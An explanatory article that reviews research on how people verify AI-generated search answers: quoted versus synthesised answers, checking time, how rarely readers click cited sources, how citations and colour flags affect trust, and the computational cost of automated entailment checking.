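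The researchers used GPT-4 to build one system for each kind. For the quotation system, GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each answer, and the software kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer to produce the paraphrase, the entailed text and the free synthesis. In the sixth system, GPT-4 wrote answers without retrieving documents, and Google's grounding service found sources afterwards. The seventh was Google's Gemini chatbot with its "Double-check response" feature, as it worked in August and September 2024.

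The 480 questions were of four types: ordinary Google searches, the same kind of search with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, and consumers' medical questions. Thirty-one crowdworkers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the citations supported each sentence while the software timed them.

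### More useful, harder to check

People rated free synthesis as much as 200% more useful than excerpts. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average could rise that much only by going from 1 to 3, so the percentage presumably comes from ratings rescaled to start near zero. In the samples the researchers inspected, between about 70% and 81% of the quoted answers already had the top rating for usefulness, depending on the type of question.

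The share of properly cited sentences fell by more than 50%. The paper's sentence counts show where the drop occurred:

| System | Words per answer | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts | 236 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Quotation | 57 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 89% | 1.3 |
| Entailed text | 33 | 85% | 1.9 |
| Free synthesis, sources first | 38 | 76% | 1.8 |
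| Free synthesis, sources afterwards | 34 | 43% | 3.1 |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 1.0 |

(The paper's own average for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15.0%.) The drop from quotation to entailed text was only five percentage points. The large drops came from the two systems that find at least some of their sources after writing, so the 50% reflects the order of the steps more than rewording.

Sentences from GPT-4 with sources added afterwards took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. Even a paraphrase took over 40% longer to check than a quotation, because the reader has to confirm that the new words mean the same as the original. With an exact quotation, the reader only has to check that the context doesn't change its meaning. A quotation can still mislead, though. One quoted answer stated that the right to property in India is "legal right but not a Fundamental Right", but on the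 source page this was a statement in a multiple-choice question.

Although entailed answers are shorter, the slower checking meant that a whole one took about as long to check as a whole quoted answer, or longer.

The best kind of answer depended on the question. For questions that combine several facts, rewording the quotations didn't make answers more useful, but entailed text helped a lot. One such question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave both directors' nationalities without answering the question, while the entailed answer began with "No". This fault appeared in 52.5% of the less useful quoted answers to such questions. For medical questions, the main fault was length, which affected 80% of the less useful answers. When asked how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quotation system joined nine quotations,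 including instructions for pricking a finger. For third-graders, each step away from quotation helped, because few web pages are free of difficult words like "bicameral".

The raters judged whether an answer seemed useful, not whether it was true. The systems are also two years old. Gemini's main fault in 2024 was writing sentences with no citation. That may matter less now, since Claude Opus 5 quoted a source for nearly every claim in the clinical-guideline test. The extra time it takes to check reworded text has probably changed less, because it depends on the reader as well as the model.

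Worledge and colleagues also asked 200 people, split evenly across four generations, which tool they would use to research four topics: a personal medical issue, their taxes, a friendly trivia game, and a science topic they had to explain to a third-grade niece. People preferred search engines for high-stakes research and chatbots for lower-stakes research. They valued search engines for reliability, variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from. They valued chatbots for convenience and personalised answers. The reported shares leave out anyone who chose a chatbot with built-in search, because few participants had used one. Such tools are now common, so the same survey might have different results today.

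### Checking with passages or with an explanation

Preferences don't show which tool leads people to the right answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested people's accuracy by having 80 crowdworkers each judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. The first group saw only the claim. Besides the claim, the second group saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, the third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation based on those paragraphs, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw the claim with two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false.

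| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims with 73% accuracy when given passages and 74% when given explanations, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and 1.0 with explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed, and they spent about as long on those claims as on the others.

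Adding the passages to the explanation didn't significantly reduce this harm, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so evidently read them. Presenting arguments for both sides reduced it, but lowered accuracy when the single explanation was right. ChatGPT could also argue convincingly for the wrong side. Its explanation supporting a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers repeated the wrong rank as if Wikipedia had given it.

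ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, and a current model would do better. If people kept responding to right and wrong explanations as they did here, their accuracy would be:

accuracy = 0.87 × a + 0.35 × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of explanations that are right. People reach 73% with passages. Explanations do better than that once a is above about 73%, and would bring people to 84% if a were 95%. A better model therefore strengthens the case for explanations on average, but it doesn't help readers who get a wrong one, and as errors become rarer, people may look for them less.

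In a later study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people used a tool that extracts data from documents and could check its output against the full text, retrieved passages or a model's explanation. Those who used explanations checked quickly but were again less likely to detect errors. There were preliminary signs that this was worse for complex answers.

Shopping tasks produced a similar pattern. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments. In the first, 90 people looked at five pairs of cars and picked the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine and others used GPT-3.5, which answered from memory. The GPT-3.5 group took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the search group, and rated the experience much higher.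 On four routine pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate (95% and 92%).

The researchers chose the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong, giving one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. Accuracy was 93% with search and 47% with GPT-3.5. None of the people who received the wrong answer asked again about the suspiciously small number, and the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable. A model that searches would make this particular mistake less often, but the experiment shows how little people are prompted to check a fluent answer.

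### How often people open the sources

Links to sources help only if people use them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to those pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

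The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and collected the overviews in April, by which time some links could have changed. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most readers would never see a mismatch between an overview and its sources. The other 99% of readers were not necessarily careless, since people don't need to check every answer about opening hours.

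People seldom open sources, even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for a chatbot with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates fit the browsing data.

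Links to sources can make readers trust an answer more even if nobody reads the sources. In Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 American adults rated AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines in spring 2024. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was about the same when one of the links was broken or led to an irrelevant page. The group with links averaged only a third of a click more per page than the group without them, so few participants can have opened many links.

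The effect on trust is small, and one bad link among several is easy to overlook. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested a cruder manipulation, entirely random citations, and found that they still raised trust. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, perhaps because they saw the mismatch or because people who already doubted the answer were more likely to check.

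*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which sources made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong ones. This is compatible with the results on trust, because links can reassure most readers and still help the few who open them.

Better design can lower the effort. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers open a citation step by step, from the excerpt to the evidence in the works that the source cites. In a lab study, people who used it wrote much better corrections of generated claims than people who used a chatbot to question the papers, with about the same effort. Interview participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked for relevant excerpts next to the answer, which they thought would make hallucinations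 easier to spot.

### Whether flags change what people believe

A checker can point readers to the doubtful parts so they don't have to open every source. The second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues is the best evidence that this can work. All 120 participants used a language model, GPT-3, and some saw its less certain numbers in red. The colour was based on the probability the model assigned to each number as it wrote, not on an entailment check. On the difficult pair of cars, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red for uncertain numbers and green for the rest.

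The colour flags worked because people asked follow-up questions. Among participants who had asked for the full comparison at once, 15 of the 31 who saw colours made a useful follow-up query on the difficult pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none.

These flags were unusually good, however, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last pair. Red therefore rarely marked a correct number, yet about half the participants who saw the colours still chose the wrong car. An entailment checker would raise more false alarms, and readers might soon learn to ignore it.

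Li and Aral tested flags that were more like a checker's output. Green marked statements with a valid reference, and orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Participants were told that orange meant Google had found differing content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points overall, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each page and clicked less. They seem to have trusted the whole answer less instead of looking into the orange parts.

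Part of the difference is that the car buyers could easily ask another question, while the highlighted answers in Li and Aral's study had no links to follow. A flag is more useful when readers can click through to the evidence. The study measured trust in the answers rather than people's ability to tell true statements from false ones.

Confidence scores and source marks can change how much readers trust an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with the same score. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted the model more when marks linked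 its answer to the source, even though they found that answer harder to check than one without marks.

The choice of unit also affects what readers see. *FACTS&EVIDENCE* (2025) colours each sentence by a credibility score, with green for 0.6 and above, and lists the separate claims in a side panel. If the score is the share of supported claims, the Ganymede sentence gets 0.67 and appears in green, even though its claim of a thick atmosphere is false. A reader would have to open the panel to find the error, and most readers probably won't. Colouring only the unsupported words would avoid this.

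### Counting the machine's work

For the operator, the cost of checking grows by multiplication. Suppose an answer has 20 subclaims, a search has found five documents, and each document fills eight chunks. Testing every subclaim against every chunk takes:

20 × 5 × 8 = 800 entailment calls

Showing the documents takes one search query. Some search systems also run a reranker on the best candidates, which might add 50 model calls, but that number doesn't grow with the length of an answer.

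Real answers can be longer than this. Agnoli and colleagues collected AI Overviews for health questions, which averaged 283 words. Those with citations cited 8.5 sources on average. At 20 words and three subclaims per sentence, an overview of average length would contain about 42 subclaims. With eight chunks per source, comparing every subclaim with every chunk would take nearly 2,900 calls.

An operator can avoid most of this work. One way is to preselect evidence, using embeddings to find the two most promising chunks for each subclaim and testing only those. Another is to give a model with a long context window all five documents at once. The table assumes 256 tokens per chunk and 20 per subclaim, and leaves out instructions and the model's replies:

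| Method | Entailment calls | Tokens the models read |
|---|---|---|
| Every subclaim against every chunk | 800 | 220,800 |
| Two preselected chunks per subclaim | 40 | 11,040, plus 10,640 to compute the embeddings |
| All documents, one subclaim at a time | 20 | 205,200 |
| All documents and all subclaims together | 1 | 10,640 |

The number of calls is a poor guide to how much text the model must read. Sending all the documents with each subclaim cuts the calls from 800 to 20 but reduces the reading by only 7%, unless the operator can store the processed documents and reuse them. Preselection cuts the reading by about 90%, but a selection error can leave out the evidence for a true statement. A single long call uses the fewest tokens, but it needs a model that can read some 10,000 tokens and keep 20 verdicts separate.

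The price per token matters as much as the method. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, the full comparison would cost 22 cents and the single long call about 1 cent. But if a small entailment model costs a hundredth as much per token as the long-context model, 800 small calls cost less than the one long call. Such a price difference is plausible, since GPT-4 cost hundreds of times as much as MiniCheck in the 2024 comparison. Splitting the answer, adding context to the parts and searching for documents all cost extra.

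Delay need not grow with the number of calls, because the 800 calls don't depend on one another and can run at the same time with enough hardware. But the steps must run in order. A checker can't test a subclaim before it has split the sentence, and it can't split a sentence that the model hasn't written. Readers therefore either wait for the checks or see the text first and the flags later, perhaps after they have stopped reading.

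Worledge and colleagues concede that their systems were too slow and used too much computing power for a public service. They suggest that cost and delay may be one reason Gemini cited so few sentences properly.

The reader's time is expensive too. Si and colleagues paid their participants at least $14 an hour, so a claim that took 2.5 minutes to check against passages cost about 59 cents in wages. At that rate, checking 20 subclaims by hand takes 51 minutes and costs nearly $12, far more than 22 cents. Those claims were unusually tricky and most would take less time, but checking by hand would still cost more even if it were much faster.

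A checker saves only part of that time, because someone still has to review its flags. If 2 of the 20 subclaims are unsupported and the checker correctly classifies 80% of both supported and unsupported subclaims, it will flag about five. Reading the passages for those five takes 13 minutes instead of 51, but the checker misses an average of 0.4 of the two errors. Readers who check all 20 by hand also miss errors. Participants in the 2023 experiment misjudged 27% of the claims with the passages in front of them.
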